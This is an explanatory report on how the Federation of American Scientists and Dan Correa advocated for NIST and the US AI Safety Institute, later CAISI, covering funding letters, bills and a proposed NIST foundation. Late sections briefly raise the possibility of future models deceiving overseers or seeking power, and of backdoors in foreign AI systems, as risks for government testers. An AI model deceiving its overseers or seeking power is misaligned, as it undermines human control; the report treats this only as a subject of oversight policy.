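# Dan Correa and the Federation of American Scientists on NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

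## What FAS, NIST and the AI Safety Institute are

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonpartisan science policy organisation in Washington. Since 2024 it has argued that the US government needs its own technical staff to test advanced AI systems and set standards for them. Its requests centre on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, and a small office inside NIST that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed that office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Dan Correa, the chief executive of FAS, has publicly supported some of these requests.

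### FAS and its chief executive

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded FAS in November 1945. They named it the Federation of Atomic Scientists and changed "Atomic" to "American" early the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. They wanted international control of atomic energy, peaceful uses for it, and freedom for scientific research. By 1948 the group had nearly 2,500 members. FAS's *Our History* credits it with a large part in passing the McMahon Act, which put the American nuclear arsenal under civilian rather than military control. This is the organisation's own, flattering account of its influence, but it means that FAS was lobbying Congress over which part of the government should be responsible for technical work nearly eighty years before it did so for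 AI.

FAS stayed small for decades. In 1969 it had about $7,000 a year and relied mostly on volunteers, and it began to rely on professional staff only in the mid-1980s. In 2018 it took up "policy entrepreneurship", which means finding people with policy ideas and training them to turn those ideas into proposals that officials could act on. Much of what FAS has published on AI comes from this work.

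Correa joined in 2019 to start the Day One Project, FAS's programme for developing such ideas. He became acting president in January 2021, after Ali Nouri left to join the Biden administration, and the board then chose him as chief executive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*. His background is in innovation policy, not AI research. He studied law and economics at Yale and was the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He then spent four years in the Obama White House as assistant director for innovation policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later he set up a council of senior federal officials on innovation and led a technology policy project at Stanford. Most of this work concerned how federal agencies fund research and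 adopt new methods. FAS's requests about NIST are largely similar, dealing more with money, staff and legal standing than with the technical content of tests.

Correa is also on the board of the Institute for Progress, another think tank. FAS's proposal for a charity to support NIST draws on one of that institute's papers.

Correa was still chief executive on 30 October 2026, when a Federation of American Scientists release quoted him under that title. The release announced that Gilman Louie, the board's chair since 2009, would step down at the end of the year and that Kumar Garg would become interim chair.

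### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute of the United States. Its oldest job, set out in the U.S. Code (2011), is to keep the national standards of physical measurement, the references against which factories and laboratories check their instruments.

NIST also works on written standards. GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a review by Congress's audit office, calls these "documentary standards" and defines them as specifications for a product's design or performance. In the United States, many are written by private bodies, where companies, users and researchers negotiate until they broadly agree on a text. The statute directs NIST to coordinate federal agencies' use of such standards and to favour those that private bodies produce.

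StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency that does not control even how other federal agencies handle their standards. NIST lists among its legal functions cooperating with industry and other governments on "voluntary consensus standards" and advising government and industry on technical problems. Congress has given regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration the legal power to keep products off the market, but it has given NIST no such power over AI. As of June 2025, no other agency had broad powers over AI either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A NIST standard can still bind a company indirectly, if a regulator adopts it or a government contract requires it.

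Watermarking is a simple example of where an AI standard would help. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported that it was among AISI's first assignments. A company can have its image generator hide a pattern in the pixels of every picture. If each company picks its own pattern, a newspaper that wants to check a photograph needs a separate detector for each. A standard would specify the pattern and how to read it, so one detector would work for all.

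An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. For example, to measure a model's capability to help a hacker, testers might give it 100 programs, each with a security flaw they know about, and count how many it breaks into. To measure its safeguards, they might ask for the same help while posing as a criminal and count how often it refuses. A model can do well on either test and badly on the other.

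Evaluations need standards too. If one laboratory allows the model ten attempts at each program and another allows it one, their scores aren't comparable. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, listed the lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems AISI was to address. This was a reason to put the evaluators inside a measurement agency, even one that lacks power.

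### How AISI began

President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, on 30 October 2023. It required NIST, among other things, to start work on evaluating AI capabilities and to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. On 1 November, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the administration announced that the Commerce Department would set up AISI through NIST. The department created the office to help carry out its duties under the order.

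The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), gave AISI the lead in federal work on making AI safe and trustworthy, focusing mainly on evaluating the most capable models. AISI was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks. It was also to work with similar institutes abroad, starting with Britain's. The 2024 strategic vision added a plan for AISI to test advanced models itself.

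Little happened in public for three months. In February 2024 the administration named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had worked on the order, as director, and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. NIST launched a consortium of over 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to work on evaluation methods. FAS joined it, and so took part in the institute's work as well as advocating for it. Its part was minor, judging by the membership fee of $1,000 a year reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site.

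In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to complain that it was planning research grants for AISI without announcing a competition. They were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, and said that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential".

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led AI ethics work at Twitter, was more positive about the choice of NIST. She told VentureBeat that its staff are federal employees, not political appointees, which she thought kept the work away from "the whims of whoever is in power". But she also called AISI "an unfunded mandate via the executive order". NIST's existing funding already had other uses. The agency reportedly had about 3,400 staff and just over $1.6 billion a year at the time, though an FAS memo puts its usual funding at $1–1.3 billion.

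### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally passes two kinds of law for a federal programme. An authorization establishes a body or programme and defines what it must do. An appropriation lets an agency spend a set sum, usually within a given fiscal year. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide written for Congress, explains that the Constitution requires only the appropriation. The House and Senate expect an authorization to come first under rules they made for themselves.

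AISI started without a statute or funding of its own. The executive order did not count as an authorization, since House precedents accept an order as one only if it derives from a statute. But the House treats broad legal authority as enough to support spending on a specific activity, and the statute of NIST, AISI's parent agency, already covers test methods, standards and technical advice. This is probably why NIST could open the office without asking Congress. Relying on NIST's authority left AISI with no claim of its own on NIST's budget.

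Congress funded the institute before authorizing it in law. In January 2024 senators from both parties asked for $10 million for the institute, and the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* gives the same figure for fiscal 2024. The article calls that sum "authorized" a few lines after criticizing the lack of congressional authorization for AISI. Strictly speaking, the sum was an appropriation, but people who follow the subject closely often confuse the two terms.

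An agency can legally spend an appropriation that has no authorization once Congress has enacted it, because the appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization", as Saturno quotes the Government Accountability Office. Such an appropriation is easier to block before enactment, because a member of the House can raise a point of order, a formal objection that the bill breaks the chamber's rules. If the chair agrees, the item drops out, but the House can waive the rule and often does. An appropriation also does not secure the next year's money, which Congress has to provide separately.

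Congress could also pass a statute without providing money. Under H.R. 8516, a bill to write the renamed institute into law, the director of NIST "shall establish" the centre, "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The word "shall" would mean that neither the director nor the president could decide against establishing it. The condition leaves Congress free to provide less money than the centre needs, or none, in which case the centre would still have legal duties but might lack the staff to perform them.

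In June 2026 the House Science Committee, whose members had complained about AISI in 2023, voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the centre by statute and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. Congress must still appropriate any money it authorizes. The authorized sum acts as a ceiling under the chambers' rules, and Congress may appropriate less. For fiscal 2026 it had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre.

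A new president can revoke the order behind such an office's duties, and the Commerce Department can then rename the office, change its work or close it without a vote. Congress can also leave the office out of the next spending bill. The Center for AI Policy warned of the first risk while Biden was still president. The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and mission, MeriTalk reported.

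A statute would make the centre much harder to close, since that would take another act of Congress. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new head four days into the job in April 2026, which casts doubt on Chowdhury's hope that NIST would be out of reach of politics. A law that only establishes the centre and lists its tasks might well have left the White House free to do the same, and it would not oblige AI companies to act on the centre's findings.

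### Correa, FAS and the authors FAS publishes

FAS sorts the publications on its website into types, including press releases, public comments, policy statements and policy memos. The differences matter because people tend to write "FAS proposes" for all of them.

Correa's 2024 statements on AISI are short quotations in press releases. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024) quoted him calling rigorous analysis of AI systems' effects "essential for building public trust". As chief executive, he commits FAS as well as himself with such a statement, but it contains little policy. His official FAS biography, *Daniel Correa*, lists twelve publications up to August 2026, and none of their titles names NIST or the institute.

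Letters and official comments are better evidence of what FAS wants. In April 2024 FAS and four other groups led a letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work, and more than 80 organisations signed it. The release from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) lists the committee leaders who received the letter and the sum requested. Somebody with authority at FAS had to agree to the text, and FAS can be held to it. But the signers ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to Amazon and OpenAI, and a text they could all accept may fall well short of what FAS would ask for alone. Comments that FAS files with an agency on its own do not require this compromise.

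Most of the detail is in the memos, which are also the publications least closely tied to FAS. Many come from a "policy sprint", in which FAS invites proposals, picks some and helps the contributors develop them. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described one such sprint, on state policy in Colorado. FAS and two partners chose nine ideas from dozens of applications, and Coloradans wrote the memos. Fellowships work in a similar way. FAS chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) presents their task as turning ideas into detailed policy proposals. When FAS publishes a memo, it vouches that the idea deserves a hearing but does not promise to lobby for it, whereas signing a letter to an appropriations committee does commit it to lobbying. In the autumn of 2026,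 FAS published two memos on checking AI systems within eleven days of each other. One proposed a new clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and the other proposed changes to the federal review of frontier models that President Trump had ordered that June. Their publication does not show that FAS backs either proposal.

Some memos are more closely tied to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) than others. *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* came out of a policy sprint, but it draws on interviews with FAS experts. Correa's *Agenda for an American Renewal*, from May 2025, is also labelled a "policy memo", so the author's name is a better guide than the label to how closely a memo is tied to FAS.

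## Funding, a statute and a NIST foundation, 2024

### The consortium and the April request

FAS joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, NIST's group of more than 200 organisations, on 8 February 2024. The members were to develop testing methods that NIST could use in its guidelines. Correa said FAS was proud to help shape frameworks that would let safety keep up with the technology, according to FAS. He made no request to Congress at the time, but did so eleven weeks later.

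On 23 April, FAS and four other groups led a letter asking appropriators in both chambers to give NIST an extra $47.7 million in fiscal 2025 for AI research, standards and testing (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The money would go to the account that pays for NIST's laboratories. FAS's press release rounded the sum to $48 million. The other lead groups were Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies on AI policy; the software trade association BSA; the Center for AI Safety; and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. More than 75 others also signed.

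Correa argued in the Federation of American Scientists' release that NIST could not do its AI work without "immediate, adequate financial support". He said that to "pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake", with both responsible AI and American competitiveness at stake. He did not say what the $47.7 million would buy. Robusto gives a list in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a January 2025 memo for ARI: research on what AI systems can and cannot do, widely usable testing techniques, evaluations of frontier models, and guidelines for deploying them. He does not price these items, so it is hard to judge whether the sum was the right amount.

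The signers had better evidence that NIST was short of money in general. They pointed out that Congress had just cut NIST's budget by over 10% and that many of its buildings were in disrepair. In *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (2024), Clara Langevin, then FAS's AI policy specialist, described black mould and leaky roofs, and cited a National Academies finding that 63% of NIST's research facilities fell below the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable buildings.

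To clarify the budget cut, the table gives NIST (2024) figures for the research account and the agency's later totals, in millions of dollars. Earmarks are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects.

| Fiscal year | All of NIST | Laboratory programmes | Earmarks in the research account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,627.3 | 890.5 | 62.5 |
| 2024 | 1,460.0 | 857.2 | 222.8 |
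| 2025 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 | none |

NIST's budget fell 10% in 2024, but its laboratories, which do the AI research, lost about 4%. Most of the cut fell on other parts of the budget. The account that funds the laboratories grew because Congress more than tripled the earmarks in it, but NIST's own scientists had less to spend. The 4% loss still mattered because the agency had just taken on a new institute.

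The fiscal 2024 law was also the first to provide for AISI. The April signers welcomed it as $10 million to establish the institute. A year later, a letter repeating the $47.7 million request described the provision more exactly, saying that NIST could use "up to" $10 million a year for AISI (Public Knowledge, 2025). That reads more like permission to spend from NIST's existing budget than like extra money. The April letter did not ask Congress to raise the ceiling, so Congress could have granted the whole request and still limited AISI to $10 million.

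Congress did not grant NIST's full request for 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee backed it, while the House proposal was $83.5 million lower, Robusto reported. In the end Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which mostly carries forward the previous year's amounts, and the laboratories again got $857 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows that the agency planned to invest $18 million of this in AI and quantum technology combined. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave NIST $55 million for all its AI research and measurement work, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The institute's share was still $10 million.

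### The case for a statute

On 29 July 2024, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee voted on a bill to authorize AISI, FAS signed a second letter. ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, led the letter and addressed it to the leaders of that committee and the House Science Committee. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) counted 50 signers, though the letter lists 49. FAS's release mostly repeats the letter's wording and includes no statement from Correa.

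Americans for Responsible Innovation and ITI (2024) first discussed businesses that see AI's potential but have held off using it, partly because they worry about what could go wrong. The two groups cited a survey in which 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier and 50% named regulatory uncertainty. Voluntary standards would reduce the risk, since a buyer could ask whether a product had passed a known test. This would matter most to firms outside the technology industry. For example, a furniture retailer that wants a customer chatbot probably has nobody who can design a test of whether it makes up refund policies.

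The signers argued that NIST is a good place to write such standards because it has no regulatory power and a long record of working with companies. Through the consortium, developers could tell NIST which tests were practical, which would make the standards easier for other companies to adopt. The signers said a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in this work. They warned that without an institute like AISI, other countries might take the lead in setting AI standards.

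The argument about small firms is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Voluntary standards don't resolve one of the two worries in the survey, which was what Congress or a state legislature will require next year. To show that NIST's voluntary tools build trust, the signers quoted testimonials on NIST's own website from companies that had used its Privacy Framework. The testimonials show that some users were satisfied, but not that more businesses adopted a technology because of the framework. The step from needing standards to needing a statute is also weak, because AISI was already running the consortium without one. A statute would mainly have made the work more likely to continue. The Republican platform that summer promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and MeriTalk reported doubts about whether AISI would last beyond the year, but the letter mentions neither the promise nor the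 doubts.

It also doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The signers listed red-teaming and capability evaluations among AISI's projects, but mainly as a way to make companies comfortable with AI. They closed with the institute's slogan that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation". The omission is surprising because the signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign largely on the danger that advanced AI could cause a disaster. But the National Retail Federation, which doesn't campaign on that danger, signed too. Adoption was probably the argument that all of them could accept, and a good one to put to Republicans. However, it leaves out much of the reason for having a government evaluator, since a model that works perfectly well in a retailer's chatbot may still be able to help someone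 build a weapon.

A third letter, sent on 21 October, came closer to that concern. In it, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked the leaders of both chambers to pass, before the Congress ended, an authorization for an institute focused on research and on testing models before their release. More than 60 organisations signed, including FAS, Anthropic and Google. The two companies had not signed the April or July letters.

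### Cruz's objection and the end of the bills

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, was the main opponent. In his opening statement on 31 July, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused AI companies of regulatory capture. He said they exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy because it burdens smaller competitors more. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and predicted that heavy regulation would push innovation to China. He wanted narrow laws against known harms instead, such as his own bill against publishing fake explicit images of real people.

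Some of this criticism is misplaced. AISI could not regulate anyone, and the bill's sponsors, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, described its standards as voluntary. A law against fake images is useful, but the government also needs evaluators to find out what next year's models will be able to do, and that work only helps if it happens before the damage.

The charge of capture is harder to dismiss. The July signers, who included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted a statute partly to protect industry's voice. They wrote that nobody was better placed than American innovators to say which guidelines were necessary. A company that helps write the test for its own model has a reason to make the test easy, or too expensive for a start-up to afford. Cruz gave no example of AISI having favoured a large company, and small start-ups and the Free Software Foundation also signed the letter. But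 the signers proposed no safeguard against capture.

The App Association (2024), a trade group for software developers, had a milder version of the same worry. It supported the $47.7 million and urged Congress to keep rejecting calls for NIST to "pick winners and losers" in standards development.

In committee, Cruz proposed replacing the entire Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). The committee approved the bill on a voice vote. The House Science Committee advanced its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. The two bills were similar enough in purpose that the October signers treated either as acceptable. The Senate bill was more loosely drafted. It required "the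 Director" to set up the institute without making clear which agency's director it meant, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) notes.

Neither bill became law. The sponsors hoped to attach theirs to legislation that Congress had to pass, but Cruz and a few other Republican senators refused to agree. After the November election, Senate Republicans withdrew from the wider negotiations on AI, Axios reported. The annual defence bill passed in December with some provisions on the military's use of AI. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called them the first and probably the only AI provisions of that Congress. Young said he would reintroduce his bill in 2025 and was "happy to call it something else".

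Broad support was therefore not enough to pass the bill. The July and October letters brought together most of the large AI companies and many of their critics, and the bill had Republican sponsors. A small group could still block it, because leaders had left themselves little time and needed agreement to add it to another bill. The idea survived in the House, where the Science Committee advanced a bill in 2026. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill that would authorize the institute and override many state AI laws, Roll Call reported. The override could lose the institute some of the support it had in 2024.

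### A charity to support NIST

FAS also looked for money for NIST outside the federal budget. In 2024 it published a memo by staff member Alex Srdanovic, who proposed that Congress create a NIST Foundation, an independent charity that could raise private money and spend it on NIST's work.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Srdanovic identified three obstacles that more appropriations alone might not remove. NIST struggles to hire specialists because companies pay much more. Federal purchasing rules slow its contracts. Its budget is unreliable, and Congress has given it less than it requested every year since fiscal 2022. His evidence on pay comes from a 2023 report by Congress's audit office, and his evidence on purchasing comes from an old inspector general's report, published in 2005.

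His model is the CDC Foundation, which supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress authorized it in 1992 and let the agency's director accept its money and services. Srdanovic wrote that it had raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for 1,400 programmes, and that it gathered supplies and money quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Langevin gave a lower total of $1.6 billion, and listed $1.2 billion for the equivalent charity at the National Institutes of Health and $124 million for the one supporting agricultural research. The agricultural figure might be the best guide for NIST, because donors give readily to fight disease and measurement science has less obvious appeal. Srdanovic conceded that he could not estimate how much a NIST charity would raise, but noted that large philanthropies had already given about $1.5 billion to AI work.

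He took his AI examples from the Institute for Progress. The foundation could pay for fellowships that compete with company salaries, fund rapid evaluations when a new model comes out, and offer prizes for difficult new benchmarks. In interviews, other FAS experts suggested uses outside AI, such as building codes for areas prone to wildfire and common standards for charging electric cars. A board with members from industry, universities, advocacy groups and NIST would run the foundation, which would be audited regularly.

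Srdanovic acknowledged that donors might try to influence the work, and cited two cases from a Congressional Research Service report. The National Football League gave money, through the health institutes' charity, for a study of a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, and allegedly tried to influence which researchers got the money. Coca-Cola gave money to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet.

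Srdanovic's main safeguard is to give donors no say over how projects are run and to have the charity tell them that their gifts will not buy a particular focus. Donors would also have to disclose their interests, and the charity could not list them as anonymous. In the NFL case, these rules would have made the alleged interference a clear violation, but they would not have stopped the league from hinting that it might withhold its next payment. Requiring donors to pay in full before anyone chooses the researchers would help more, but Srdanovic did not propose this.

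Disclosure would have done little about Coca-Cola's funding of diet research, because the company's interest was obvious and the concern was that it paid for the research at all. The rule against buying a focus might have helped if the charity had put the gift into a general fund. But Srdanovic also wrote of donors disclosing interests in "projects they would like to fund", which suggests donors could still choose which projects to support.

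The same problem would be worse for AI, because AISI tests the models of the companies with the most money to give. Under Srdanovic's rules, a developer could openly pay for rapid evaluations of frontier models, including its own. It would have no formal control over the results, but the evaluators would know who was paying for the next round. Banning companies under evaluation from donating money for evaluations would address this directly, but the charity would lose some of its most likely donors.

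### The EPIC Act

Members of Congress were already working on a similar idea. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act in June 2024 to create a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). FAS endorsed the bill, according to Langevin, so support for a NIST charity was the organisation's position as well as an idea in a memo. The House Science Committee approved the bill within a week, but Congress did not pass it before the term ended. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* reported that Stevens and Obernolte reintroduced it on 1 April 2025 and that four senators introduced a companion bill.

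Under a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), such a charity could give fellowships, housing and health insurance to "NIST associates", researchers who work with NIST but are not its employees. The bill does not provide for topping up the salaries of NIST's own staff. The charity could also sign its own contracts. Any money it transferred to NIST would come under the usual federal limits on research funding, so it would have to spend the money itself to keep its speed advantage. NIST could contribute between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, and the charity would have to plan to support itself within five years.

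The bill is stricter on disclosure than Srdanovic's memo. The charity would have to publish the name of every donor each year and any restrictions on how it could use the gift. Board members and staff could not take part in decisions that affect their financial interests or those of a business in which they have a stake. Donors could still attach conditions, subject only to "appropriate limits", and the eleven voting board members would decide what is appropriate. The bill would not bar gifts from companies whose products NIST evaluates.

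The bill has stalled again. AIP's tracker, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no House action after the bill's introduction, and PolicySoup's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) shows the Senate version still in committee in June 2026.

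## Keeping the institute through a change of administration, 2025

### The repeal and the layoffs

AISI still had no statute to protect it when the administration changed. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to the institute. AISI survived because the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. Three days later, Trump signed another order that started a review of those actions and called for an AI Action Plan to set out the administration's policy.

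AISI's position worsened in February, when its leader left and its staff were not sent to the AI summit in Paris. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its staff. According to the report, the cuts would gut AISI and remove more than half the staff of CHIPS, the federal programme that subsidises chip factories and research. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious. Some employees had received verbal notices, but its sources said that officials had not made a final decision on how many to fire. Fortune (2025) wrote that AISI was "effectively done for anyway".

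The plan targeted probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss. Although this criterion had nothing to do with AI, it would have hit a new office much harder than NIST's older laboratories. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) pointed out that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector.

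The actual cuts were far smaller. On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 2% of its staff. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). It isn't clear why the plan shrank. That month eight technology groups warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that downsizing NIST could weaken the American AI industry, MeriTalk reported, but they may have written too late to affect the firings.

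### Continuity as a Republican argument

In February the White House had asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. The Federation of American Scientists replied with a long list of recommendations, including one to support AISI as "a Key Pillar of American AI Excellence". FAS argued that AISI's benchmarks and security tests reduce the risk of unreliable AI, which makes people abroad trust American models more and so adopt them more readily. FAS had signed a similar argument about adoption in July 2024, with less emphasis on foreign customers. It also noted that bills to write AISI into law had bipartisan support.

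FAS asked only that the plan "prioritize AISI as a pillar of AI policy". The recommendation included no budget and no request that the administration protect AISI's staff, whose jobs had just been at risk. FAS placed it in a group of recommendations about existing institutions, and introduced the group by crediting the previous Trump administration with laying the groundwork for American leadership in AI. FAS did not mention there that AISI dated from Biden's presidency.

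Two other recommendations would have given the government new work on dangerous AI. One was an early warning system for capabilities that could help attackers. For example, if a company found that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs power stations, it would confidentially tell a central government office. The White House would then have the relevant agencies form a working group with the company and others, so that utilities could fix the flaws before the model's release.

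The other was an incident reporting hub, which would collect confidential reports of problems with AI systems already in use. FAS suggested NIST as a possible host for the hub but left open which agency would run the warning system. Reporting would be voluntary, which is a weakness because companies have the least reason to report their most embarrassing failures. Confidentiality would help only if companies trusted the government to maintain it.

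FAS also wanted NIST to work on explaining AI decisions, measuring AI's energy use, sharing health data safely and detecting fake images. It acknowledged that NIST needed more money and specialists, and its remedy was the proposed NIST Foundation.

Correa made the argument from continuity more directly about a different policy, the inventories that federal agencies publish of how they use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was reviewing the rules for these inventories, and on 6 March FAS and 16 other organisations asked the administration to keep the inventories as detailed as they were. In the press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2025), Correa described them as "continuing the work set forth by the first Trump administration" in an executive order of 2020. He said they helped people understand how deeply the government relied on AI. For instance,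 the Department of Homeland Security had reported 158 active uses, 29 of them high-risk, and had documented how it was reducing the risks for 24 of those.

The Federation of American Scientists addressed *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) to Russell Vought, the head of OMB, who had signed guidance on the same inventories in Trump's first term. The argument was well chosen for him, and it was accurate, since Trump had started the inventories and Congress had later written them into law.

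FAS got part of what it asked for. In April OMB replaced Biden's guidance with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept the requirement that agencies update their inventories every year. FedScoop reported that later instructions reduced the number of categories in the inventories. This is weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone, because the law already required inventories and OMB could only change the details. Unlike the inventories, AISI had neither a statute nor a Trump order behind it.

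### The May funding letter

On 15 May FAS and 23 other organisations asked appropriators in both chambers for more money for NIST's AI work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the Senate version and Public Knowledge (2025) the House version. The signers repeated NIST's March 2024 request for $47.7 million. NIST had not yet submitted a new budget. The signers also noted that Trump's outline budget for fiscal 2026 gave NIST a single line and did not refer to its AI work.

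The signers were therefore asking a Republican Congress to fund a request from Biden's final year in office that Trump had not repeated. The request gave them a specific figure, but Republicans had little reason to defend it. The coalition had also shrunk from more than 80 organisations to 24, and Anthropic was the only large AI developer left in it. The signers now put more emphasis on preventing the misuse of AI against public safety and national security, which the July 2024 letter had barely mentioned.

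### From AISI to CAISI

Lutnick announced on 3 June that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which limits he meant, since AISI had no power to impose any. He also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards", and Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory".

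Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI would remain inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models and help write guidelines. The department made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, while tests for safety and vulnerabilities continued.

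The clearest addition was work on foreign AI. CAISI was to assess the capabilities of adversaries' systems, look for backdoors in them (hidden ways for an outsider to take control) and track other countries' progress. AISI had been meant to cooperate with similar institutes abroad, whereas CAISI was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI's tasks did not include methods for authenticating AI-generated content, which had been one of AISI's first.

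The department also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would deceive its overseers, so a strict reading of the phrase could leave out some of the most serious risks. The statement did not rule out work on those risks, so a lot would depend on how CAISI's leaders read it.

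In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group had campaigned to save AISI and had reason to read the change generously, but the list of tasks mostly supports his reading. The administration kept the evaluators for reasons FAS had also given, mainly security and American competitiveness, though there is no evidence that FAS's comment was decisive.

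### The CAISI+ memo

On 11 June, eight days after Lutnick's announcement, FAS published a proposal for a much larger version of the centre, called CAISI+. A fellow wrote it during a six-month, part-time AI safety programme that FAS ran with the Aspen Institute, and its design and figures are the fellow's rather than FAS's. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced the programme's six memos, including this one.

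*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, argued that CAISI did good evaluations but was too small to assess the most advanced models independently or to respond if one of them caused an emergency. It put CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. That comparison is rough, because the memo lists the British figure as £100 million of initial funding and doesn't give the period it covers.

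CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including whether they could help build weapons and whether they deceived people or sought power. It would also fund and carry out research on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. The fellow argued that this research would help AI companies as well as the public, because a serious AI accident could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident had damaged the nuclear industry.

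The most unusual function was emergency response. By law, the director of CAISI+ would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy. The director could put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing, contact the national security adviser directly, and call emergency meetings of the NSC's senior committees. If testers found today that a model in public use could take down hospital networks, they would probably have to report it up through NIST and the Commerce Department. The director of CAISI+ could tell the White House the same day.

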